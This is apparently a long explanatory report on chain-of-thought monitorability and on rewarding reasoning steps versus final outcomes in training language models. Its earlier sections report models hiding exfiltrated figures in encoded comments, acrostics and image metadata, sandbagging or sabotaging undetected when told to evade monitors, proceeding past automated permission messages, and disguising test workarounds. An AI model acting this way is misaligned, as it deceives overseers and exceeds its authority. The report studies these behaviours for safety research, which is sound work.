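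In the remaining runs, the model picks C 8 times out of 12 with the hint and 2 times out of 12 without it. The hint therefore accounts for about six of the eight hinted C answers, though nobody can tell which six. OpenAI's formula for these evaluations adjusts for this ratio, which is the increase in the rate of C answers divided by the rate with the hint. Without that adjustment, a monitor that catches 80% of the influenced answers and clears 90% of the others would score 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

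The filter changed one of OpenAI's own results. On an evaluation of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), monitorability had seemed to fall late in a training run. But the model had mostly stopped sandbagging in response to the hint, so there was little sandbagging for the monitor to detect. With the new filter, too few questions qualified after about step 600 to report a score.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes prompting a general-purpose language model to rate whether a model's reasoning is legible and whether it covers what a reader would need to reach the answer. But these ratings don't directly test whether a monitor catches misbehaviour.

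### What the 2025 tests found

OpenAI found most leading reasoning models fairly monitorable. In almost every setting, a monitor that read the chain of thought did much better than one that saw only actions and final outputs. Some results were weak, including very low scores on a task about whether a model was flattering the user.

Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. Asking a model afterwards whether it had done something sketchy also helped, mostly because of its reasoning about the question, which revealed more than its answer.

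Because of the link with length, developers can make reasoning easier to monitor by choosing a smaller model that reasons for longer over a larger model that reasons briefly. OpenAI trained a family of models over a hundredfold range of pretraining compute and found that the smaller model can match the larger one's capability and is easier to monitor when it does. The smaller model needs many more tokens, and so more computing power. The developer also gives up a little capability, because the larger model would have improved more with the same extra computing power. OpenAI calls these drawbacks a monitorability tax. Its size is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once and tested capability only on maths, science and coding.

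Running the monitor also takes computing power, an estimated 20% on top of what OpenAI's monitored models use, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

OpenAI also tracked monitorability over two of its largest reinforcement learning runs and found little change on average, with some improvement early on. But monitorability fell on tasks that needed little reasoning, such as science questions with a hint that gave away the answer, where the reasoning became shorter during training. This decline was an early warning, because more capable models can do more tasks without writing much.

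### GPT-6 Astra

By September 2026 the decline had spread beyond a few tasks. In its *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI acknowledges that the new model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls the decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability substantial.

OpenAI used Sol as the monitor and varied what it could read. When the monitor read only the chain of thought, it did worse on Astra than on Sol at most reasoning lengths. It also did worse on Astra when it read the full record of reasoning and actions. It did better on Astra when it saw only actions and outputs, but the reason was not always reassuring. In one task, both models smuggled out confidential figures, but Astra usually put them in encoded comments, which were easier to spot than Sol's hiding places, such as acrostics and image metadata.

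Most of the gap came from Astra writing less reasoning, and sometimes none. When OpenAI compared longer reasoning chains of equal length, the gap largely closed in several evaluations but remained in others. A patient's opinion could shift Astra's answers to health questions while its reasoning gave a justification that seemed independent of that opinion. On impossible coding tasks, Astra often presented a workaround as normal code organisation, while Sol more openly described bypassing the constraint.

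The more serious change is that Astra seems able to do longer tasks without a chain of thought. Tests by the UK AISI suggest that the length of these tasks, measured by how long they take a human, may have grown about tenfold. This weakens the argument from necessity. OpenAI doesn't plan to offer a mode with no reasoning, but a model that can solve harder tasks without a chain of thought can also misbehave without showing it there.

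When OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, the model could underperform on tests, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being detected. In one evaluation, just telling it about a monitor could make it shorten its reasoning. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide its reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so the risk may be largely limited to tasks it can do without writing out its reasoning.

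OpenAI released Astra anyway because its tests suggested that the model was better behaved. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misalignment as Sol. That is encouraging, but the drop is harder to interpret when the model also reveals less to monitors. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra often wrote that it was being tested, and concluded that the model's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

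That conclusion depended on reading the reasoning, as did one of the UK AISI's findings. The institute found that Astra sometimes asked permission for an action, received only an automated message, and continued anyway, even when it had recognised in its reasoning that the message was automated. Without the reasoning, this could look like an honest misunderstanding.

Astra also has more control over what appears in its reasoning than earlier models had. OpenAI is fairly confident that significant direct grading of the reasoning did not cause this, and quite confident that changes in architecture did not either. If that is right, leaving the reasoning ungraded isn't enough to keep it trustworthy.

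Architecture may still affect monitorability more broadly. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes a looped design that allows some reasoning outside natural language. OpenAI researchers objected that the original report caused undue alarm. A later OpenAI study, as Inc. Russia describes it, attributes the loss of transparency from GPT-5 to Astra to architecture, training methods and efforts to save computing power, as well as greater capability. A developer who rewards brevity may therefore leave less evidence to monitor, even without grading the reasoning's content.

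OpenAI wrote in the system card that it would not let monitoring degrade further beyond a limit unless it had new ways to show that good behaviour generalises. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) adds that the company evaluates monitorability during training as well as before deployment. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects current auditing methods to get worse. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports his proposal that developers agree not to pass certain measures of capability until they reach a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors.

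An outside check on OpenAI has begun under an agreement that Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Six Apollo staff will spend four months examining, among other claims, whether OpenAI's training rewarded subversion and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

### Correcting the result instead of the reasoning

The obvious complaint is that this policy leaves bad reasoning unpenalized. If a model reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the sixes, a monitor may notice the mistake, but the model still earns full marks because the answer is correct.

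Supporters reply that the developer can correct what the reward measures. Adding fractions like 12/24 to the training set makes the trick fail. In the coding example, the developer can store the tests where the agent can't change them. Deletion then earns nothing, however the agent describes it, and the honest fix still earns 0.4. OpenAI's September guidelines take this approach. They recommend using AI agents and human reviewers to clean up training data, and adjusting graders to penalise attempts to exploit the environment.

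A monitor can also stop harm without changing any reward. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that OpenAI's system flagged a model within 15 minutes of it reaching the live internet, and that a person began a review three minutes later. The system also reads actions and internal activity, so the detection can't be attributed to the chain of thought alone.

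The reply is convincing where a developer can write a better check, but much less so for 30-year forecasts, where the quality of the reasoning may be the only thing to reward. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that process supervision could help with tasks whose results are hard to evaluate. Someone who wants AI to do these tasks may have to grade the reasoning and accept that grading makes it weaker evidence.

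### Whether repairs are a grade in disguise

If developers fix an environment because of something a monitor found in the reasoning, the reasoning still affects later training. Korbak and colleagues call this a possible evolutionary pressure across training runs.

Suppose an environment contains 100 exploits. Models mention 80 of them in their reasoning and use the other 20 without mentioning them. Developers read the reasoning and fix the 80. The next model can exploit only the remaining 20, so training now reinforces cheating that monitors miss, even though nobody graded the reasoning.

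This pressure is probably much weaker than a penalty. After a repair, two attempts that use the same exploit earn the same reward however their reasoning is worded, so that environment doesn't reward the model for changing its wording. Developers also repair environments far less often than a training run updates the model. The difference could narrow if AI agents start to repair environments continuously while a model trains.

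Some uses of a monitor are closer to grading than they look. If developers throw out each flagged attempt before the update, the agent earns nothing for a deletion it admits to but still earns 1 for one it conceals. This is almost the same incentive as in the table's last column. Developers can avoid it by repairing the environment for every later attempt, particularly if they also search for exploits in ways that don't rely on the reasoning, such as inspecting actions or running hidden tests. Korbak and colleagues leave open how much indirect pressure it takes before a model's reasoning stops being useful.

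## Do rewards for individual steps train better reasoners?

Developers can improve the outcome reward by repairing the training environment, without grading any reasoning. Grading the steps takes more work and may make the reasoning less reliable as evidence, so it is worth doing only if it brings some other benefit. It could produce more right answers, fewer flawed steps behind the right answers, or the same performance with less labelling and computing. A method can achieve one of these without the others, and some of the best-known experiments counted only right answers.

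### Training and using a step grader

A process reward model is usually a language model with a different job. It reads a problem and a solution and, at the end of each step, outputs a probability $p_t$ that the step is correct. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) describes the usual arrangement, in which the model makes its prediction at the last token of each step and trains on all the steps at once. If the label $z_t$ is 1 for a correct step and 0 for an incorrect one, training reduces

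$$L = -\sum_{t}\big[z_t \log p_t + (1-z_t)\log(1-p_t)\big].$$

A grader that gives a step a score of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to this loss if the step is correct and about 2.3 if it isn't, so the loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

An outcome reward model can have the same design. In experiments by Uesato and colleagues, it also made a prediction after every step, but all the steps in a solution shared one label, which recorded whether the final answer was right. For the attempt that cancels the sixes in 16/64, the outcome labels are 1 and 1, while the process labels are 1 and 0. *AutoPSV* (2024) shows that a well-trained outcome model therefore estimates, partway through a solution, the chance that the solution will end in the right answer. *LeanPRM* (2026) reports that step labels mostly come from human annotators or from the results of sampled continuations, and that both sources produce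 some wrong labels.

The simplest way to use a grader is to leave the policy alone. The policy writes many solutions to a problem, the grader ranks them, and the system returns the best one. Under the product rule that Lightman and colleagues used, ten steps at 0.95 give

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60,$$

while nine steps at 0.99 and one at 0.20 give

$$0.99^{9} \times 0.20 \approx 0.18.$$

The two solutions have similar average step scores, 0.95 and 0.91, but the product is much lower for the solution with the one bad step. Multiplying also penalises long solutions, since twenty steps at 0.95 give only 0.36. Uesato and colleagues didn't need to multiply, because their process model predicted whether all the steps so far were correct, and its score after the last step covered the whole solution.

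The developer can instead use the step scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. A grader that ranks solutions well may still be a poor source of rewards, because the policy can learn to exploit the grader's errors during training, as happened with DeepSeek's helpfulness reward. Ranking alone doesn't carry this risk because it doesn't change the solutions the policy writes.

### Similar accuracy, sounder solutions

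Uesato and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with 7,118 for training and 1,319 for testing. Their most outcome-based method started with a model prompted with only five worked examples. The model generated 96 solutions to each problem, the researchers trained it on only those with the right final answer, and then they repeated the cycle. Their most process-based method trained the model to imitate human solutions line by line. They also trained models by reinforcement learning against each kind of reward model.

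At test time, every system generated 96 solutions and chose one by majority vote or with a reward model. For each system, human raters then looked for mistakes in 200 solutions that had reached the right answer.

| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Wrong final answers | Flawed solutions among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
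| Final answers only | Outcome model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Process model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Reinforcement learning against an outcome model | Outcome model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning against an outcome model | Outcome model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning against a process model | Process model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

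The top two rows show why accuracy isn't enough to judge a model's reasoning. On 1,000 problems, the model trained on final answers would get about 765 right, roughly 150 of them with flawed reasoning. The model trained on human solutions would get about 777 right, roughly 90 of them with flawed reasoning. An accuracy benchmark would measure only the 12-problem difference in correct answers, not the difference of about 60 in how many of those answers came from flawed reasoning.

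One flawed solution answered a question about how many face masks a man uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly worked out that he uses six masks a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by two and got the right answer, 12.

The percentages of flawed solutions are noisy because the raters often disagreed. When the model trained on final answers reached the right answer, both raters found a mistake in its solution 7.9% of the time, and at least one did 31.7% of the time. For the model trained on human solutions, these figures were 4.8% and 18.0%. Outcome training looks worse by either measure, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

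Sounder reasoning also made it easier to tell which answers to trust. Uesato and colleagues let their systems decline to answer the 30% of problems where the reward model was least confident. This cut the rate of wrong answers to about a fifth of its original level for the imitation-trained model, but only to about a third for the one trained on final answers.

This is good evidence for process supervision, but imitating human solutions is different from earning rewards for individual steps. The bottom two rows of the table are a more direct test of step rewards, and they show close to a tie. When each policy gave a single answer without choosing among samples, the one trained against the process model got 34.4% of answers wrong, slightly worse than the other's 31.2%.

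This is probably because the outcome model had learned to grade steps. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a bad step was easier for the model than working out the final answer. The process model was also at a disadvantage because people had labelled only 1,560 solutions for it, so the researchers started its training from the outcome model's weights.

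Uesato and colleagues warn that this may not happen outside mathematics, where a false step usually spoils the answer. If users rate an assistant by how satisfied they are, it may be able to raise its score by manipulating them. An outcome model trained on those ratings could then learn to reward manipulation, and training a policy against that model would give no signal that anything was wrong.

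### Choosing among competition solutions

Lightman and colleagues moved to harder problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. A version of GPT-4 wrote the solutions, and the researchers trained a process model on human labels for steps in these solutions. They trained an outcome model on 100 solutions per problem, labelled by checking the final answers.

Lightman and colleagues report that the process-supervised model picked a solution with the right final answer for 78% of problems in a representative subset of the test set, choosing from up to 1,860 candidates per problem. The outcome model reached 72.4% on the same task, and majority voting reached 69.6%.

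The performance gap between the two graders widened as the number of candidate solutions grew. A larger pool contains more good solutions, but also more bad ones that the grader mistakenly scores highly. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) takes the widening gap as a sign that the process model is much more reliable.

A step label is informative because it locates the mistake. In a sample of the labelled data that *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) examined, solutions had an average of 7.7 steps, and labellers marked 11.2% of the steps as errors. If an eight-step solution ends in the wrong answer, a label on the first bad step shows where it went wrong, while an outcome label leaves all eight steps as possibilities.

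Lightman and colleagues acknowledge that their two large training sets weren't directly comparable. The outcome model had about ten times as many solutions, chosen at random, while the process model had solutions picked for being convincing but wrong, which probably taught it more per example. The researchers therefore ran smaller experiments in which their large process model replaced the human labellers, so they could train graders on the same solutions with different kinds of labels. The graders trained on step labels still did better.

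OpenAI described the result as a negative alignment tax, since the method it considered safer also performed better, "at least in the math domain". That holds for graders that choose among finished solutions, but Lightman and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning to improve the model that wrote the solutions, so they didn't show that step rewards would train a better model. The 78% figure also counts correct final answers, so it doesn't show how many of the chosen solutions contained mistakes.

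### Rewarding a step for the progress it makes

Developers training a policy also have to deal with credit assignment, which GRPO leaves unsolved. One approach is to reward correct steps, but a correct step can be useless, since a model can restate the question repeatedly without making a mistake.

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, propose to reward a step for how much it changes the chance of reaching the right answer. Suppose a model solves a problem in 6 of 20 attempts when it continues from one point, and in 10 of 20 when it continues from the end of the next step. Its estimated chance of success has risen from 0.30 to 0.50, so the step earns +0.20. In symbols, the progress of step $a$ from situation $s$ is

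$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s),$$

where $V$ is the chance of success before the step and $Q$ is the chance after it.

Many earlier automatic methods used $Q$ itself as the step score. In an invented example, the model has a 0.30 chance of success before it writes anything.

| Step | Chance of success afterwards | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Restates the question | 0.30 | 0 |
| Sets up the right equation | 0.50 | +0.20 |
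| Rearranges it clumsily | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| Solves it correctly | 1.00 | +0.55 |
| Total | 2.25 | +0.70 |

If the reward is the total in the middle column, the policy can gain another 3 points by restating the question ten more times, even though the progress total doesn't change. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded a policy with the chance that a strong solver would succeed after each step, the policy learned to rephrase the question and never solved it.

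The total progress is 0.70 because the intermediate values cancel:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(Q_t - Q_{t-1}) = Q_T - Q_0 = 1 - 0.30.$$

The starting chance $Q_0$ is fixed for each problem, so the only way to increase total progress is to succeed more often. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie prove more generally that rewarding progress, measured with any policy, leaves the best policy unchanged. Rewarding $Q$ instead can make a policy look optimal even when it is worse than the best by at least a third of the reward scale.

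Progress rewards therefore affect how quickly a policy learns, and only if the developer measures progress with a suitable solver. Using the policy itself as the solver adds nothing, because outcome training, averaged over many attempts, already favours each step according to how much it raises the policy's own chance of success, much as it favoured diagrams in the earlier GRPO example. Setlur and colleagues instead use a separate policy, called a prover. They give each step the credit $Q^{\pi} + \alpha A^{\mu}$, where $\pi$ is the policy being trained, $\mu$ is the prover and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the progress reward.

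The prover must not be too strong. Suppose a step raises the policy's chance of success, $p$, from 0.2 to 0.4. A prover that makes $K$ attempts and succeeds if any of them is right has a $1-(1-p)^K$ chance of success.

| Prover | Chance before the step | Chance after the step | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy itself | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Best of 4 attempts | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.28 |
| Best of 32 attempts | 0.999 | nearly 1 | less than 0.001 |

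The 32-attempt prover nearly always succeeds, so its success rate is almost the same after a good step as after a useless one. A prover that nearly always fails has the same problem.

Setlur and colleagues compared their method with reinforcement learning that used only outcome rewards, on versions of Google's Gemma model with 2 billion and 9 billion weights. Progress rewards improved test accuracy by more than 7% over the outcome-only runs at both sizes, and the 2-billion-weight model reached the outcome-only accuracy about six times faster. Previous attempts to use automatically labelled process rewards in reinforcement learning had gained only 1–2%. The smaller model was the better prover for both policies, even though both soon overtook it.

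The benefit seems to come from exploration. Progress rewards reinforce a promising step even if the attempt later fails, so the model keeps trying different routes. With 64 or more attempts per problem, the outcome-trained 2-billion-weight model solved fewer problems than the same kind of model before reinforcement learning. The progress-trained model solved more than the outcome-trained one at every number of attempts up to 128.

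None of this makes the reasoning sounder. Suppose a policy has a 60% chance of simplifying 16/64 correctly, and then it cancels the sixes, which is invalid but gives the right answer, 1/4. Its chance of success rises to 100%, so the invalid step gets a reward of +0.4. Setlur and colleagues accept this because they want step rewards to produce correct final answers, and they argue that a model may need trivial, repetitive or incorrect steps to get there. Progress rewards are outcome feedback spread over the steps. They also depend on what happens after a step, so they lack the protection that MONA gets from approving each step in advance.

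### How much data outcome feedback needs

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie show that, under certain conditions, learning from outcomes requires much less extra data than the credit assignment problem suggests. The problem is that the total reward for an attempt doesn't determine the reward for each step. If a ten-step attempt earns a total of 0.7, countless combinations of step rewards could add up to that number.

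The analysis uses a fixed set of attempts from an existing policy. Each step has a true reward. The learner receives every step's reward under process feedback, but only the total for each attempt under outcome feedback. The method for learning from outcome feedback has three stages.

1. Use part of the data to find a step-reward function $\hat r$ whose sums match the observed totals as closely as possible.
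2. Use $\hat r$ to fill in the missing step rewards in the rest of the data.
3. Run any standard method that learns from step rewards.

Their main theorem limits how far the estimate can be wrong. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

$J(\pi)$ is the policy's true average reward, and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is its average under the fitted rewards. $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ is the number of recorded attempts, and $\mathcal R$ is the set of candidate reward functions, which has to include the true one. The symbol $\lesssim$ means "at most, up to a constant".

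The remaining quantity, $C(\pi)$, measures data coverage. It is the largest factor by which the new policy is more likely than the old one to reach a particular situation and take a particular action there. For example, a route might have ten junctions in a row, where either turn leads to the same next junction. If the old policy turned left or right at random and the new one always turns left, the new policy turns left twice as often at each junction, so $C$ is 2. The old policy made all ten left turns only once in 1,024 attempts on average, so an analysis that compared whole routes would have a factor of 1,024 instead.

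The proof has to deal with errors that cancel. The fitted rewards might be too high for early steps and too low for later ones, yet still add up to the correct totals. But if many recorded attempts pass through the same intermediate state, they combine different paths into it with different paths out. The errors can cancel across all these combinations only if every path in has nearly the same error and every path out has nearly the opposite error. Errors this uniform have little effect on the estimate for a new policy.

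Under this bound, keeping the error fixed as tasks get longer requires data in proportion to $H^3$. Doubling the number of steps requires eight times as much data, a large increase but far smaller than the exponential growth that comparing whole routes can produce. The standard guarantees for process feedback also depend on $C$. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie conclude that any performance gap between the two kinds of feedback probably comes from the algorithms people use, not from a basic shortage of information in outcomes. The gains from progress rewards fit that explanation, because they come from using outcome data better.

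The result is less reassuring for language models than the junction example suggests. A language model's situation normally includes all the text so far, so different routes never lead to the same situation. Because the last situation contains the whole trajectory, $C$ in the example would rise from 2 to 1,024. Process and outcome feedback would still have similar guarantees, but both could require an impractical amount of data.

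The theorem also covers only existing data, whereas in reinforcement learning the policy usually generates new attempts as it learns. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies that case. It gives an algorithm that learns efficiently from outcomes when a single distribution of data could cover everything the candidate policies might do. But it also constructs a two-step problem, with a reward that depends on $d$ features, where outcome feedback is far less efficient. With step rewards, a known method needs a number of attempts proportional to about $d^2$, while any method that uses outcomes alone needs a number that grows exponentially in $d$. Step rewards can therefore have a large statistical advantage, though it is unclear how often practical tasks resemble this problem.

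Neither paper addresses the main safety objection to outcome feedback, which is that the reward may be wrong. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie treat the outcome as the sum of the true step rewards, so both kinds of feedback always rank attempts the same way, which isn't the case in the 16/64 example. If a test suite gives full marks to an agent that deletes a test, the theorem shows only that the agent can learn to earn those marks from less data.

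### A small test from 2026

Palandye, Glick and Kaul compare the two kinds of reward directly in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*. They used GRPO to train a half-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, and changed only the reward. Their process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for writing more than 1.5 times as many steps as the reference.

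| Reward | Right final answers, 1,319 problems | Logically valid solutions, 45 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 53.75% | 40% |
| Process only | 63.73% | 22% |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.10% | 60% |
| 50% process, 50% outcome | 57.40% | not reported |
| 10% process, 90% outcome | 49.30% | not reported |

The process reward raised accuracy by ten points, but the model's reasoning was valid less often. The paper's results contradict its abstract, which says that process-only training improved the validity of the steps. The process-only model tended to write long solutions with repeated steps and contradictions. It even earned the step reward on a smaller share of its steps than the outcome-only model did (64% compared with 77%).

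This is plausible, because the reward checked only whether a number matched the reference, not whether the argument around it made sense. The last calculation in a reference solution usually gives the final answer, so even the "process only" reward favoured right answers. The mixed reward scored much higher, at 60%, but the untrained model scored 56% on the same 45 problems.

The researchers ran each kind of training only once and caution that the accuracy differences aren't statistically confirmed. The difference in validity between process-only and outcome-only training is about eight problems. The study therefore doesn't establish which reward is better, but it gives a reason to check the reasoning separately even when training rewards individual steps.

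### Accuracy, soundness and cost

For final accuracy, the evidence favours step-level feedback most clearly when a grader chooses among finished maths solutions. The evidence from reinforcement learning is mixed. Progress rewards helped in the Gemma experiments, but Uesato and colleagues found little difference between rewards from process models and rewards from outcome models. Even the larger Gemma model had less than a seventieth as many weights as DeepSeek's R1, which learned to reason well without step grades. Step rewards may well help small models more, since small models fail more often and learn less when only their final answers are checked.

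The soundness of a model's reasoning depends on whether the feedback reflects the validity of that reasoning. In the 2022 experiments, human solutions, human step labels and outcome models that had learned to recognise bad steps were all associated with fewer flaws in the reasoning. Developers who reward progress or matching numbers shouldn't expect the same benefit. The best evidence still comes from grade-school arithmetic, because few researchers have paid people to check the working behind right answers.

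Rewarding individual steps is harder for a developer short of human labor than for one short of computing power. Uesato and colleagues point out that a final answer takes one to four tokens of human-provided text per question, while a full solution takes hundreds. Training a step grader can take very little computing power compared with training the model it grades. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates that fine-tuning the grader in Lightman and colleagues' experiment took about 0.001% of the computing power used for pre-training. It also estimates that the improvement over outcome supervision was roughly what eight times as much pre-training would have produced. The 0.001% figure doesn't include the work of collecting the 800,000 human labels.

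Progress rewards avoid the human labels, but estimating each step's effect takes many extra attempts. A single solution with eight steps and 16 continuations from each needs 128 more completions. Setlur and colleagues report a sixfold speed-up in training iterations, from which a developer would have to subtract the compute used to train the progress grader. One grader can serve a whole training run, so a net saving is more likely on long runs, provided the grader's scores remain useful as the policy changes.

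## Who can judge a step, and how the judgment goes wrong

A step grader is useful only if its scores separate sound steps from faulty ones. Developers get these scores from people, repeated attempts to finish the solution, other language models, or programs that check particular claims exactly.

### Human annotators

People usually read a solution line by line and mark the first mistake. Later lines are hard to label. For example, if a solver writes $x = 2$ when $x$ is 3, the algebra that follows may be valid but uses the wrong number.

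*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses such labels to test graders. It contains 3,400 solutions by twelve open models to problems ranging from grade school to olympiad level. For each solution, a grader has to identify the earliest wrong step or say there is none. The annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and had passed an exam, but they still hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem, so the researchers gave them reference solutions.

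Three experts labelled each solution, and up to two more joined until three agreed. The researchers discarded about 30% of solutions, mainly because no three experts agreed. Among the flawed solutions they kept, the first three experts agreed on 67% of those to grade-school problems but only 48% of those to problems from Omni-MATH, the hardest set. Human labels are therefore slow and expensive to collect, and least consistent on hard problems. The benchmark also leaves out the most disputed cases, so graders may do worse in practice than on the benchmark.

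The labels also show that, among solutions with correct final answers, the share containing an error rose from 3.5% on grade-school problems to 51.8% on Omni-MATH.

### Estimates from repeated completions

Developers can replace human labels with the estimate behind progress rewards, which is the share of continuations from a step that reach the right answer. If two of eight continuations reach it, the step's score is 2/8 = 0.25. Some developers train on this fraction, called a soft label. Others use a hard label, which counts the step as correct if any continuation succeeds, so this step would get a 1.

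Suppose the model writes 7 × 8 = 54, then usually rechecks its arithmetic and corrects the product to 56. If seven of eight continuations reach the right answer, the false step scores 0.875. A correct step on a difficult problem might score only 0.25 because the model usually fails to finish the solution from there.

Hard labels have the same problem. If a model succeeds 10% of the time from a correct step, the probability that all eight continuations fail and the step gets a 0 is $0.9^8 \approx 0.43$. If it recovers from a wrong step 10% of the time, the probability that at least one continuation succeeds and the step gets a 1 is 0.57.

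This method reintroduces outcome feedback, because nobody reads the step. The step's label depends only on whether later completions pass the answer check, so when the check misses an error, the label does too. Generating these completions also takes a lot of computing power.

### What Qwen found when it compared the labels

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared sources of labels at Qwen, Alibaba's AI team. They tested each grader on choosing the best of eight solutions, and on ProcessBench. The ProcessBench score is

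$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b},$$

where $a$ is the share of flawed solutions in which the grader finds the first error and $b$ is the share of sound solutions it clears. A grader that approves everything scores 0.

| Source of step labels | Training samples | Right answers, best of eight | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated completions | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| A language-model judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
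| Human annotators | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The two tests rank the sources in opposite orders. The differences in the best-of-eight column are small, and a simple majority vote did better than all three, at 66.2%. But the best-of-eight test counts only final answers, so a grader can lose points by rejecting a right answer reached through faulty steps. The grader trained on human labels was the best at finding errors, with less than a third of the data.

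On Omni-MATH, the grader trained on completions found 12% of the errors and accepted only 54% of the sound solutions. We would expect such a low acceptance rate if completions from correct steps on hard problems often fail to reach the right answer. The grader trained on human labels found 30% of the errors and accepted 86% of the sound solutions.

Several public graders had also shifted towards judging outcomes. In more than 40% of the solutions they scored, they gave their lowest score to the last step, which usually contains the final answer. When solutions are ranked by their lowest step score, such a grader works much like an outcome model.

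Zhang and colleagues reduced the errors by keeping only samples where the completions and a model judge pointed to the same step as the first mistake. The filter kept about 40% of the samples, and a grader trained on them did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all of the judge's labels. With more data and the same filter, their 7-billion-weight grader scored 73.5 and a 72-billion-weight version scored 78.3.

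### Language-model judges, and a judge trained on outcomes

A developer can also ask a general-purpose model to criticise each step. This costs much less than hiring mathematicians, and the model can explain its verdict. But some models judge steps much better than others. In Qwen's tests, GPT-4o scored 61.9 on ProcessBench, while o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, scored 87.9.

Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, trained a judge without any step labels. In their method, Thinking-Induced Process Supervision (TIPS), a model reads a problem and a finished solution, reasons about them, labels each step, and predicts whether the final answer is right. It earns a reward of 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 otherwise. GRPO then reinforces everything in the successful responses, including the unchecked step labels.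 The idea is that checking the steps carefully leads to better predictions about the answer.

This training, using 3,200 solutions, raised a 4-billion-weight reasoning model from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench. GPT-5.4-Instruct and Claude 4.7 Opus, both prompted as judges without further training, scored about 79. When Fan and colleagues trained a related model to solve maths problems instead, its ProcessBench score barely changed, so the gain probably doesn't come from better mathematics alone. A version that gave its labels without first reasoning gained only 0.7 points, compared with 13.9 for the same model when it could reason.

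They give a mathematical reason to expect this:

$$I(Z;Y\mid R) \ge H(D\mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D\mid Y,R).$$

The left side is how much information the judge's reasoning $Z$ adds about the true step labels $Y$, beyond what the network's internal state $R$ already contained. On the right, the first term is the uncertainty about the outcome $D$ before the judge reasons. The second is the uncertainty associated with the judge's error rate $P_e$, and the third is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if the step labels were known.

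Suppose two outcomes are equally likely at first, which is one bit of uncertainty, and the judge errs 5% of the time, which subtracts 0.29 bits. If the step labels leave only 0.1 bits of uncertainty about the outcome, the reasoning must contain at least 0.61 bits of information about the steps. If the labels leave 0.7 bits, as they might for an agent's work, this minimum falls to 0.01 bits.

This guarantee doesn't show that the judge can locate the faulty step. Reasoning that consisted only of the word "wrong" could satisfy it, because a wrong answer usually means that some step is faulty. The ProcessBench results are therefore better evidence on this point.

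Those results have limits too. In a human check of 60 cases, the non-reasoning version of the model found the first error in 47 and explained it correctly in 38 of those. On agent tasks, where the agent may fail because of something it didn't do, accuracy at finding the first error rose only from 43.7% to 49.1%. With one weaker starting model, outcome predictions improved while step judgments got better and then worse, apparently because the model found a shortcut.

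TIPS suggests that process and outcome feedback are less opposed than people often assume. Outcome labels can train a model to judge steps, much as Uesato and colleagues' outcome model learned to recognise bad ones. A developer still has to decide whether to reward the model being trained for its steps or its result. TIPS's success also depends on faulty steps usually leading to a wrong answer, so it is weak evidence about forecasting or policy. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) supports more caution even about mathematics, finding that step annotations remain particularly important for ProcessBench.

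### Programs that check claims exactly

Some steps contain claims that a program can check. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) used such checks to train models, a method they call verifiable process supervision. They tested it mainly on chess puzzles. They first trained models on 10,000 analyses that stated, in a fixed format, which piece a move would capture, how play might continue, and who would probably win. Because the format was fixed, a simple program could extract these claims and compare them with the rules of chess or the calculations of Stockfish, a strong chess engine.

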